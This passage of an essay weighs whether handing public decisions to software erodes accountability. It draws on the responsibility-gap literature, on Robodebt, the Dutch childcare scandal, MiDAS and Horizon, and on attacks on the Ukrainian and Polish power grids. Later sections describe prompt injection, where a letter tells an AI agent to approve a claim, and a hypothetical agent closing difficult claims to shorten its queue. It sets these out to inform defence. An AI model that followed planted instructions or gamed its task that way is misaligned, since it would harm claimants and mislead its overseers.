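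The argument applies to fewer systems than people often assume. HMRC's matching program did not learn, and staff could have predicted its faults and did predict some of them. Many learned models also stay fixed between updates, so the operator can at least test the version in use before relying on it. Matthias might answer that nobody can read what a neural network has stored, and that test statistics do not guarantee that any particular decision will be right.

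A more damaging problem is that Matthias counts cases where human supervision is impossible "for economic reasons" as a lack of control. But a manager who decides that supervision costs too much is exercising control, and a forum can ask her to defend that decision. His example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer has the same weakness. Its designers accept more false alarms to miss fewer cancers, and Matthias concludes that they can't justly be blamed for the false alarms. He may be right, but the reason is that they made a defensible choice between two kinds of error. They have given a good account of their conduct, so this is not a case where no one can be asked for one.

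Matthias recognises that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but sets this aside as a separate matter. This kind of responsibility is the main issue when a handover to machines is proposed. Even if the people in charge cannot foresee a particular decision, they may still be able to foresee that some decisions will be wrong, limit the damage and decide whether to use the system at all.

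Later critics go further. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), rejects the narrow view of responsibility in the argument's first step. He argues that holding someone responsible is a flexible set of practices, including blaming, demanding answers and changing behaviour, and that people can extend some of these to machines. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), focuses less on the premises about control than on the alarming conclusion drawn from them. He finds it unclear when such gaps would arise and doubts that they would have the bad consequences usually predicted. Königs's doubt is more useful here because societies already live with harms that are nobody's fault. Matthias himself mentions that they spread the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance.

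Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the problem into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and the active responsibility of people who should prevent harm. An agency might close only some of these gaps. If a learned model wrongly stops a family's benefit despite careful testing, perhaps nobody deserves punishment, but the agency can still explain how it chose and tested the model, restore the payment and change the system. Nissenbaum recommends presuming that somebody is responsible until a careful inquiry shows otherwise, and AECL's repeated denials help justify that presumption.

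### When people want someone to punish

Explanation and compensation may not satisfy the victims. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) argues that people who suffer harm look for a wrongdoer who deserves to be punished, and that many philosophers of law think they are right to do so. Robots will cause more and more harm, but they can't deserve punishment. If the people behind them don't deserve it either, there is nobody the victims can rightly punish. Danaher thinks this gap is much harder to close than a gap in liability, because a law can make a company pay for an accident regardless of fault but can't make it deserve punishment.

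*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) challenges the moral authority of the desire for retribution. It groups this desire with other intuitions that some acts call for punishment, whatever good the punishment does, and argues that the origins of these intuitions give reason to distrust them. If that is right, a court has no duty to provide a culprit, even if people still want somebody to suffer.

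The desire could still have effects. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, though they may have had other motives, such as dislike of being used as test subjects. The greater danger is probably that an agency will satisfy the public by punishing whoever was nearest, such as one of the reviewers who had 14 seconds for each case. Human institutions look for scapegoats too, but they can usually choose from more people who took part in the decision.

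### What an auditor can learn from a program

Hager's experiments point to an advantage of machines that Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein develop in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). It is hard to prove discrimination when an employer rejects a candidate, because the employer can give a respectable reason and may even believe it. An auditor can't rerun the employer's decision with only the candidate's sex changed, but can routinely run this test on a program. The auditor can also look at the data the developers used, what they told the program to predict and how each version performed. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect than it is in human decisions, provided the law requires companies to keep these records and lets the right people see them.

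Suppose the invented agency suspects that its program treats applicants from one district more harshly. An auditor could take 1,000 past applications, change only the postcode and run them again. If 40 outcomes change, the postcode alone made the difference in those 40 cases. A caseworker given the same 1,000 files twice might remember them, guess the purpose of the test or be in a different mood. Angelova and colleagues needed tens of thousands of cases to find out whether bail judges' discretion helped.

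Changing the postcode will reveal nothing if the program leaves out postcodes but uses something closely related to them, such as the distance to the nearest office. An auditor would then have to compare outcomes between districts and judge whether the differences are justified. Rerunning a program also does little to show whether its developers chose the right goal. And the ability to rerun a program helps only if somebody uses it. AECL could have tested fast typing at any time in the ten months between the first accident and Hager's discovery, but it was looking for reasons why an overdose was impossible.

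The auditability argument therefore supports machines only if the agency can keep every version of the program and its inputs, and an outside auditor is allowed to run them. The agency can check for these rights before signing a contract. Without them, it replaces a human decision-maker with a program whose workings are a trade secret.

### Organisations that nobody can complain to

The office that a machine replaces may not have been accountable either. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which a decision comes from rules or procedures and the people it affects cannot reach anyone able to change it. A traveller whose flight is cancelled can shout at the employee at the gate, but that employee did not set the airline's policy and cannot depart from it. Davies calls this a sink because the complaint never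 reaches the manager who set the policy, and so cannot affect how the organisation behaves.

An accountability sink doesn't need a computer. It can be a thick rulebook or a committee that has since dissolved. Davies's idea weakens any argument that compares a real program with an ideal official who listens, explains and takes responsibility. Automating a sink can still do harm, because an employee at a gate can sometimes bend a rule or warn a superior that it is causing trouble, and a program will do neither unless somebody has designed it to. Before an office is replaced, an assessor could check what happened to its last hundred complaints and how many of them changed a rule. If none did, the old office sets a low standard, and a program with a working complaints route might well improve on it.

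### A clerk, a committee and two kinds of program

The comparison is clearer if we assess each decision-maker on one part of accountability at a time. For example, a clerk, a committee, a program with fixed rules or a model trained on past cases might decide an application for a loan or a benefit.

| | Clerk | Committee | Fixed-rule program | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it explain its decision? | Yes, but the stated reason may not be the real one | Through minutes, which may hide disagreement | An engineer can trace which rules applied | Experts can test which inputs matter, but may find no readable rule |
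| Can a forum question it? | Yes, and the clerk can consider unexpected facts | Yes, but members may answer differently | Only by running it on other inputs | By running it on other inputs; any reasons it writes may not be the real ones |
| Can a forum judge it? | Case by case; a pattern of bias is hard to prove | As a body; each member's part is hard to separate | Yes, by comparing its rules with the law | Mostly by its errors over many cases |
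| Can a forum sanction it? | Yes | Rarely as individuals | No, but its owner can correct the rule | No, and retraining may introduce new errors |

The clerk's greatest advantage over a machine is in answering questions. The Blog of the APA (2023), published by the American Philosophical Association, explains why with the example of a loan. An applicant can tell a human adviser about a circumstance the form did not ask about, whereas a program can take in only the kinds of data its designers planned for. A model that reads ordinary text can accept more kinds of information, but the applicant still cannot be sure it gives an unusual fact the right weight. The blog also warns that the adviser may be prejudiced, and that a program trained on prejudiced people's decisions can reproduce their bias.

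A program that follows fixed rules is easier to check than a clerk, because an official can print the rules and a tribunal can compare them with the law, which it cannot do with a clerk's private reasons. However, the program applies its rules as written even to cases nobody foresaw. People debating policy on "algorithms" often overlook how different such a program is from a learned model. An agency that needs its decisions to stand up on appeal may do better with the simpler program, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

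When it comes to sanctions, people seem clearly more accountable than machines. A commenter on Masley's blog objects that the purpose of accountability is to change bad behaviour, not to punish, and that developers can change an AI system's behaviour by training it. This is partly right. An owner who corrects a faulty rule corrects it for every later applicant, while a manager who disciplines one clerk may have no effect on another. But the prospect of consequences still has to influence a person, because somebody has to find the program's fault, admit it and pay for the repair. The AECL case shows how long a company can put that off.

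Whether a handover to a machine reduces accountability therefore depends more on which person and machine are involved, and what access the forum gets, than on the choice between a person and a machine. A secret model is probably less accountable than a clerk who hears appeals, but a system with published rules, a complete log and a named owner is probably more accountable than a committee that keeps poor minutes.

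### Decisions the public cannot follow

A system can pass all these tests and still face an objection that has little to do with blame. Danaher raised it in another article, *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), which uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure and constrain decisions. He worries that such systems may collect data about people without their knowledge, and that they may be opaque. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if the people subject to them can take part in the process and understand it to some degree. If complex algorithms take over, decisions may improve while fewer and fewer people can follow the reasoning behind them. This resembles a familiar objection to rule by experts, that being right does not by itself give someone the authority to rule others.

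The benefits agency could have a named director, regular outside audits, a tribunal that corrects mistakes, and a learned model that makes fewer errors than its caseworkers did. If a claimant asked why she was refused, the true answer could be that a combination of several hundred factors put her just below the threshold. The director could prove that the model was accurate, and could lose her job if it wasn't. The claimant still couldn't dispute the reason for the refusal, because nobody could give her one that she could argue with.

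Most citizens don't understand how central banks set interest rates or how regulators approve medicines, yet few people call those decisions illegitimate. Elected politicians delegate them to experts and can take them back. This is a good reason not to reject machine decisions just because the public doesn't understand them, but it is weaker when experts don't understand them either. Economists outside a central bank can dispute its reasoning in public, and a newspaper can report the dispute. With an opaque model, outside experts may be able to say only that it has performed well so far.

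How much this matters depends on the decision. Few people would want to take part in balancing a power grid from second to second, and they can judge the result by whether the lights stay on. A refusal of benefits or bail is different, because the state uses its power against a particular person who may have good grounds to object. Applying the full-accountability test to such a decision leaves some of the legitimacy problem in place, because naming the director and threatening her with dismissal does not make the model easier to understand. The agency could require that the model only recommend further inquiry, and that every refusal rest on a written ground that a caseworker has checked and the claimant can contest. That would take more time and might make decisions somewhat less accurate.

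## What happened when governments automated decisions about people

Requiring a caseworker to check the grounds for every repayment demand would have stopped most of Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), a Federal Court judgment in the victims' class action. The government admitted during the case that it had no proper legal basis for these debts.

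### How averaging creates a debt

Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records covered longer periods, often a whole year. The program divided the recorded income evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other half. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150. She truthfully reports that she is earning nothing.

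| Each fortnight on benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$175 |
| Benefit paid | A$600 | A$600 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$425 |

Over 13 fortnights she appears to owe A$5,525, though she owes nothing. Averaging can also miss a real overpayment. If someone hides A$2,000 earned in a single fortnight and has no other income that year, the average is about A$77 a fortnight, which is below the A$150 limit. The program finds no overpayment, even though the person should repay that fortnight's whole benefit.

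Averaging is accurate for people with steady earnings, but many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. It is a particular problem for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains. Murphy declared that a debt was invalid if the government had relied only on averaged tax data, without evidence that the person's earnings were likely to have been steady.

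The government asked people to explain the discrepancy and treated them as debtors if they didn't. It then took the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, lost A$11,500 from her account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026).

### Who knew, and who answered for it

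In 2021 Murphy thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful. He wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. He approved a settlement of about A$112 million. A royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen.

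Beach (2026) bases much of the account in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* on these documents. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told the responsible ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The version prepared for Cabinet a few weeks later stated that no new legislation was needed, left out any mention of averaging and claimed that the way of assessing income would not change. The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

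Several people could have stopped the scheme at that point. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister, allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently reversed. In the commission's view, it was apparent by early 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, but it continued for almost three more years. Appeal tribunals had repeatedly rejected averaging, but each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the department kept using the method against everyone else.

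In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement, which provides up to A$475 million in compensation on top of the first. It covers a claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was, though no court has tried that claim. Beach expected the fixed payments of A$1,000 or A$1,750 to be finished by February 2027 and the individually assessed payments by July 2028.

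Officials faced much lighter consequences. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reports that the National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people referred by the royal commission, partly because it thought it unlikely to find significant new evidence. It opened an investigation in April 2025. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* finds that two of the six engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, and referred nobody for prosecution. Key admissions made during its investigation could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

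Australia has been slow to change its rules on automated decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for them, with a clear route to review and published business rules, and a body to audit such systems. According to Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), the government still had no date for draft rules in November 2026, and a bill from an individual MP was before parliament. The article also reports that a tool that sets the level of home care for older people often underestimates their needs, and that the assessors may not correct its errors.

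### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked afterwards whether they had qualified. From 2013 to 2019 it used a program to score the risk that an application was wrong, and staff examined the applications with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority later found discriminatory. Staff couldn't see why a particular parent had received a high score.

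The program chose which files to examine, but rules and officials determined what happened next. The authority could reclaim a whole year's allowance over a small mistake. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove she had paid the last €200 of her own share might have to return all €10,000. According to Joop's opinion article *Waarom dit geen compensatie is, maar onvolledig rechtsherstel*, officials also treated parents as fraudsters without evidence, and objecting was almost pointless. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

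In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, concluded in a memo that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. The authority did not follow her advice. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month, although Mark Rutte returned as prime minister of a new government a year later. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

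Palmen later became the minister in charge of repairing the damage. About 69,000 people applied for redress, and the state recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims. Each victim is due at least €30,000, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), and some who lost a home or a job are claiming more. By March 2026, about 19,000 parents had asked for more compensation and 3,300 had received it. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) estimates that one committee would have needed another 15 years to clear its queue of 9,000 parents, so the government asked them to choose a faster route.

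Even the faster routes were behind schedule in September 2026. The foundation that handles most of the claims was settling about 300 a month, but needed to settle at least 675 a month to meet the target for the end of 2027 (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026). In October the government sent parliament a bill that clarifies the steps, deadlines and support for parents (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026). In November a court in The Hague held the state liable to three children of one affected mother, but it considered the family exceptional, so other children cannot automatically rely on the ruling (De Dagelijkse Standaard, *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*).

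### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 the US state of Michigan began using MiDAS, a system that checked unemployment benefit claims for fraud. Like Robodebt, it could average a person's earnings, in this case across the weeks of a quarter, and so make an honest claim look false. It sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If they didn't answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

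The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in 2015. It later reviewed 40,195 such findings and reversed about 85%. It also reviewed 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part, and reversed about 44%. The staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the difference between the two rates does not measure how many errors they prevented.

Michigan had refunded about $21 million by August 2017. People who had lost wages, homes or good credit also wanted damages, but the state argued for years that they could not sue for them. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that they could, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, seven years after the automatic findings had stopped. As in Australia, most of the money came from the public, not from the people who had approved the system.

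### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office held the wrong people accountable for software errors. Its branches are mostly run by subpostmasters, self-employed people whose contracts made them answerable for missing money. From 1999 they had to use Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system that sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. Courts convicted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015, and some 236 went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. The public inquiry sees a "real possibility" that Horizon contributed to 13 suicides, The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports.

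English law made these convictions easier. Until 2000, a prosecutor relying on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement, which critics considered a burden in ordinary cases, and courts went back to presuming that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. A subpostmaster could in principle produce such evidence, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's faults, and a defendant who asked for them might first have to show some reason to think Horizon was faulty.

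The presumption is reasonable for a pocket calculator, which anyone can test, but much harder to defend for a large system that only the accuser and the system's supplier can examine. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

The inquiry found that some senior people at the Post Office knew the first version of Horizon could make errors, and that some employees knew of faults in the version that replaced it in 2010. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that an expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office could have told the people it had already prosecuted, but many of them learned what had happened only years later. More than 500 subpostmasters sued, and in December 2019 a court ruled that the original Horizon had not been reliable. They received £58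 million, most of which went on legal costs.

Parliament quashed the remaining convictions in England and Wales as a group in 2024, because clearing them one by one was taking too long. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) counts 611 convictions quashed under that law and £1.44 billion in redress paid by the end of January 2026. Fujitsu had accepted a moral obligation to contribute but had paid nothing. Police had identified 53 people of interest and interviewed 13 of them under caution, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. The police aim to send files to prosecutors in early 2028, but say this could slip by up to five years unless they can double the size of their team. Any trial could then come more than 30 years after the convictions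 of 2000.

### How much accountability would have prevented

Horizon shows why the full-accountability test has to be applied to the right person. The subpostmasters were named individuals who were answerable by contract and faced prison, but they couldn't inspect or correct the software, so punishing them more severely would not have uncovered any bugs. A Post Office director who expected prison for concealing faults would have had a strong reason to disclose them, and the prosecutions might have ended many years earlier.

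The test result is even clearer for Robodebt, because the legal doubts were in writing before the scheme began. An official or minister who expected to answer for them personally would probably have asked for a firm legal opinion or a change in the law. In Michigan, an accountable manager could have had someone check 20 automatic findings by hand before the rest went out. At the error rate the agency later found, about 17 of the 20 would have been wrong.

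The government's own lawyers warned about Robodebt and tribunals repeated the warning for years, but nobody with authority settled whether it was right. Senior officials receive many warnings, most of which aren't followed by a disaster, and the important ones are easier to recognise afterwards. That doesn't explain why a warning from these sources went unresolved.

The Dutch case is harder to explain by officials' weak accountability. An official who feared punishment could have pointed out that the country's highest administrative court approved of full repayment. Officials might have become stricter if they had expected parliament to punish them for missing fraud. Accountability would have had to include judges and lawmakers, and its effect depends on what the people enforcing it demand. If they want more money recovered, firm accountability can make this kind of harm worse.

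### What the machines added

Officials could have done much of this without software, including ignoring lawyers, demanding excessive repayments and prosecuting innocent people. Australia's welfare department had used income averaging before Robodebt, though not in the same way.

A program that averages incomes makes the same mistake for every applicant in the same position, and that consistency can look like a sign of quality. A clerk who does the same gets only her own files wrong, and somebody may notice when a colleague reaches a different answer. Software also processes cases faster than complaints can be heard. Robodebt had affected hundreds of thousands of people before a court case ended it.

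One advantage of uniform errors is that an agency can find everyone they affected. The Australian settlement can group people by how the government calculated their debts and pay many of them a fixed sum without further proof. In the Netherlands, where the harm depended more on each family's dealings with officials, the state has had to assess tens of thousands of families individually.

Automation also made it cheap for governments to put the burden of proof on citizens. Robodebt covered benefits going back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people might need to find payslips from an employer that had closed years before. Establishing a debt had once taken an employee's time, but sending a letter costs very little, and if the person didn't reply, the government treated the automated estimate as correct. Claimants in Michigan were in much the same position. Murphy stressed that the government had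 far more money and information than the people it pursued, and was far better able to argue its case.

An accountable official could refuse to shift the burden. But even a careful owner who fears punishment will sometimes miss an error, and the program can quickly repeat the same error across many people before anyone notices. That risk remains even under full accountability, and it calls for a limit on how many people a new system can affect before someone independently checks its results.

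### A system that Amsterdam withdrew

Amsterdam imposed that kind of limit. The city developed a program called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed further investigation, and hoped it would be fairer than its caseworkers and lead to fewer investigations. The city consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients, and the council opposed the plan. It also tested the program for bias before using it, and later gave journalists access to the model and its results.

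The first version wrongly flagged too many people who were not Dutch nationals. The developers reweighted the training data, which reduced this bias, and in 2023 the city tried the program on real applications for three months. A new bias appeared against Dutch nationals and women. The program also flagged more people than the city had wanted and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project that November.

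People whom Smart Check wrongly flagged faced an unnecessary investigation, but the program did not create a debt or convict anyone. The city could stop using it easily because caseworkers were still doing the job. But the trial did not make the caseworkers' decisions fairer, and any biases they had remained after the city withdrew the program because of its biases.

### The cases nobody records

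These four failures show how automation can do harm, but not how often it does. They are well documented because they did enough damage to lead to lawsuits and inquiries. Programs that pay the right benefits on time don't prompt inquiries, and agencies may never disclose the bad prototypes they drop. Researchers can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many systems governments run. The Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research group, has called for a public register of these systems. Without one, general claims about automated government are hard to check.

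Human errors are recorded unevenly too. If 500 clerks each wrongly refuse a dozen people a year, 6,000 people suffer, but there may be no common cause for a court to examine or a newspaper to report. A program that refuses the same 6,000 people for one reason can become a national scandal. Counting scandals therefore makes machines look worse than the offices they replaced. But some automated errors never come to light, because people pay debts they don't owe or assume the computer must be right.

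Someone judging a proposed handover can ask the agency to recheck random samples of decisions from the old office and from a trial of the new system, rather than rely on famous cases. The number of successful appeals is a poor substitute. Most people who received a false Robodebt never took it to a tribunal, so a low appeal rate would have made the scheme look better than it was.

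## Judging the risk that an attacker takes over the system

Rechecking a random sample of a program's decisions shows how often it makes mistakes, but not whether somebody could use it to harm the people it serves. A program may decide every case correctly until an intruder changes it. An assessor therefore also has to ask who besides the owner could send the system commands, how much harm those commands could do, and how staff would regain control.

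When people run a system together, each controls only part of it. In a power grid, a dispatcher phones a substation to have an engineer open a breaker, and the engineer can refuse an order that sounds wrong. Software puts control of all the parts in one place, so an attacker who takes it over needs nobody else's agreement. The attacker can do this remotely, because companies connect their control systems to networks so that staff and suppliers can work from elsewhere, and someone with a stolen password can use the same connection. Once inside, the attacker can act as fast as the system does, because it checks what an account is allowed to do, but not who is using it or why.

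A takeover can do the most harm in operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and run physical processes such as power, water and transport. An intruder there can stop a turbine or release untreated sewage, which is more dangerous than the data theft or destruction possible in an office network.

### Attacks on energy systems

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, is based on interviews at six Ukrainian organisations. The team could not examine the technical evidence, but many of the accounts agreed. Several people outside the companies used stolen logins to open breakers at more than 50 substations, and the attacks on the three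 companies began within 30 minutes of each other. The attackers disabled operators' keyboards and mice, so the operators could see the supply being switched off on their screens but could not use their computers to stop it.

The outages lasted several hours. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, a North American information centre for the electricity industry, and SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, rates the effect as low on a national scale. It also describes the three companies as particularly interesting targets because they had automated their networks enough for someone to open breakers remotely at many substations. The companies had no plan for such an attack, but restored power by switching to manual operation. ICS-CERT attributes their quick recovery to their experience of running the network by hand, and warns that American infrastructure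 generally relies more on automation.

Around midnight on 17 December 2016, a substation north of Kyiv shut down. UNIAN's *Ukraine probes suspected cyberattack on Kyiv power grid* reports a loss of 200 megawatts, about a fifth of what the capital uses at night. *Ukrainian Power Company "99% Certain" Blackout Result of Cyber Attack* (Tucker, 2016) puts the number of people affected at 100,000 to 200,000. The head of the national grid company said that staff switched the equipment to manual, began restoring power after 30 minutes and finished within an hour and a quarter (Interfax-Ukraine, *Overnight loss of power in parts of Kyiv city, region*, 2016).

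In 2015 the attackers had operated the breakers themselves, by remote control. In June 2017 two security companies described malicious software that can send such commands by itself, and linked it to the Kyiv outage. E-ISAC and SANS's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) rates that link as only "possibly true", because the grid company had not confirmed finding the software, but considers the software capable of causing the same outage. If the link is real, attackers automated this step within a year.

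The most recent of these attacks came on 29 December 2025, during freezing weather in Poland. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national response teams for computer attacks, attackers damaged control equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms. Grid operators could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska calculates that the grid would have stayed stable even if they had all stopped. On the same day, security software blocked an attempt to destroy data at a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers.

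CERT Polska did not disclose another attack from that day until August 2026, in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. At about 7 a.m., a steam turbine and a water treatment system stopped at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The attackers had switched off the controllers and locked them with a password. Half an hour later, staff began resetting the controllers and reloading saved copies of their programs while the attackers were still in the network. No customer lost heat or electricity. From a control room, an attack can look just like an accident or a faulty update. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so staff assumed that one of them had made a mistake.

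| Attack | Loss of supply | Duration | How staff recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power | Several hours | Switched to manual operation |
| Kyiv, 2016 | 100,000 to 200,000 people lost power | Up to 1 hour 15 minutes | Switched the substation to manual |
| Poland, 2025 | No customers lost heat or power | Short outage inside one heat plant | Reset controllers and reloaded saved programs |

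Politicians have sometimes described the danger more strongly. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* quotes a senior minister who said the Polish attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. CERT Polska's analysis of the grid does not support this claim for the wind and solar farms. The attacks on the heat plants were probably more dangerous, because a long failure there could have left people without heating in midwinter.

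None of these attacks caused anything like the long blackout in the imagined grid case, in each case partly because staff could work without the automated system or rebuild it quickly. Dismissing those staff after a handover may not make an attack more likely, but it will probably make the outage longer. ICS-CERT advises companies to plan for a control system that is working against safe operation. A hijacked system is harder to deal with than one that has simply broken down, because it can undo the operator's corrections.

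### Misusing a program's authority

An attacker doesn't always need to steal a login. Suppose the invented benefits agency has a program that can open every claimant's file and send claimants copies of their own. A man asks for a copy but enters his neighbour's reference number. He isn't allowed to see her file, but the program is, so it sends him a copy. Computer scientists call such a program a confused deputy, because someone has tricked it into using its authority for them. In ordinary software the remedy is fairly clear. The program should check what the requester is allowed to see, and ignore its own wider permissions.

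The problem is harder to solve for an AI agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts or other software. Agents built on language models have no fully reliable way to separate their instructions from the documents they work on, because both are in ordinary language. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means putting text in a document, email or web page that the agent then treats as an instruction. For example, a letter to the agency might contain a sentence telling any AI system that reads it to approve the claim. A clerk would probably show the letter to a supervisor, but an agent might approve the claim, and the agency's log would show an authorised account making a permitted change.

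The harm an attacker can do this way depends on the agent's permissions. If the agent only drafts replies, a caseworker has a chance to catch a bad one. If it reads letters from strangers and can also make payments, anyone who writes to the agency has a chance to influence a payment. The agency can reduce this risk by letting the agent summarise letters while a separate program with fixed limits makes the payments. Asking a reviewer to approve each payment would help less if she had only 14 seconds for each.

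### What governments advise

Two official documents give advice on these risks. The earlier one, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), is for companies that run critical infrastructure. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies, and the nine agencies come from seven countries. The document advises companies to understand the particular risks of AI, consider whether they need it, govern and test it, keep human oversight, and make sure the system can fail safely. It also advises them to consider using an established tool, if one meets the need, before trying something newer and more complex.

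Its firmest warning concerns large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The agencies doubt that AI is reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions on its own, and note that it can give operators plausible but false information. They also advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. The principles also cover AI agents, so this advice applies to any proposal to put an agent in charge of a water plant.

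Other recommendations would limit what an intruder could do. Companies can send data out of the control network for an AI system to analyse, without giving that system permanent access to the network. Because some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, companies can also require suppliers to disclose any AI in their products and to let the operator switch it off. Staff can learn to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses, which would also help if an attacker were feeding the system false readings.

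The agencies want any process that uses AI to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. The attacks in Ukraine support this advice more strongly than they support keeping a human in the loop. In 2015, people at the controls could see what was happening, but the attackers had locked them out. The companies could restore power because they had another way to run the network. But the agencies, like Bainbridge, worry that staff who rely on automation may lose their manual skills.

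The later document, published on 1 May 2026, is about AI agents in general. Agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it together. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls it the first cybersecurity guidance from these countries specifically about such agents. According to NCSC-NZ's *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services*, it covers threats to agents and weaknesses within them, as well as risks that arise from how the agents behave. It divides the risks into five classes, which might look like this in the benefits agency:

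- **Privilege:** An agent has more access than its task requires. One that answers questions about opening hours can also see claimants' bank details.
- **Design and configuration:** Somebody sets the agent up badly before it starts work, for example by giving it a password that several other programs share.
- **Behaviour:** The agent acts in a way its owner did not intend. It might close difficult claims to shorten the queue, or follow an instruction hidden in a letter.
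- **Structure:** Connections between agents, tools and other systems let a problem spread. An agent that misreads a letter passes a false summary to the agent that calculates the payment.
- **Accountability:** Nobody can establish why the agent acted or who gave it permission to. The log records a payment but not the document that prompted it.

The agencies therefore treat accountability as one of five security problems, which shows that the other four need different remedies. An inquiry can use a complete log to find out who gave an agent access to bank details, but somebody still has to take that access away. The other four problems might not persist under full accountability, however, since a director with a lot to lose would cut back an agent's permissions before anything went wrong.

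The advice on operational technology suggests a similar limit for an office. An agent that has to read material from outsiders should not also be able to take actions that staff could not reverse, such as sending money abroad or deleting the only copy of a file. An agency might accept a higher risk for a task that staff can easily redo.

### How much AI could help an attacker

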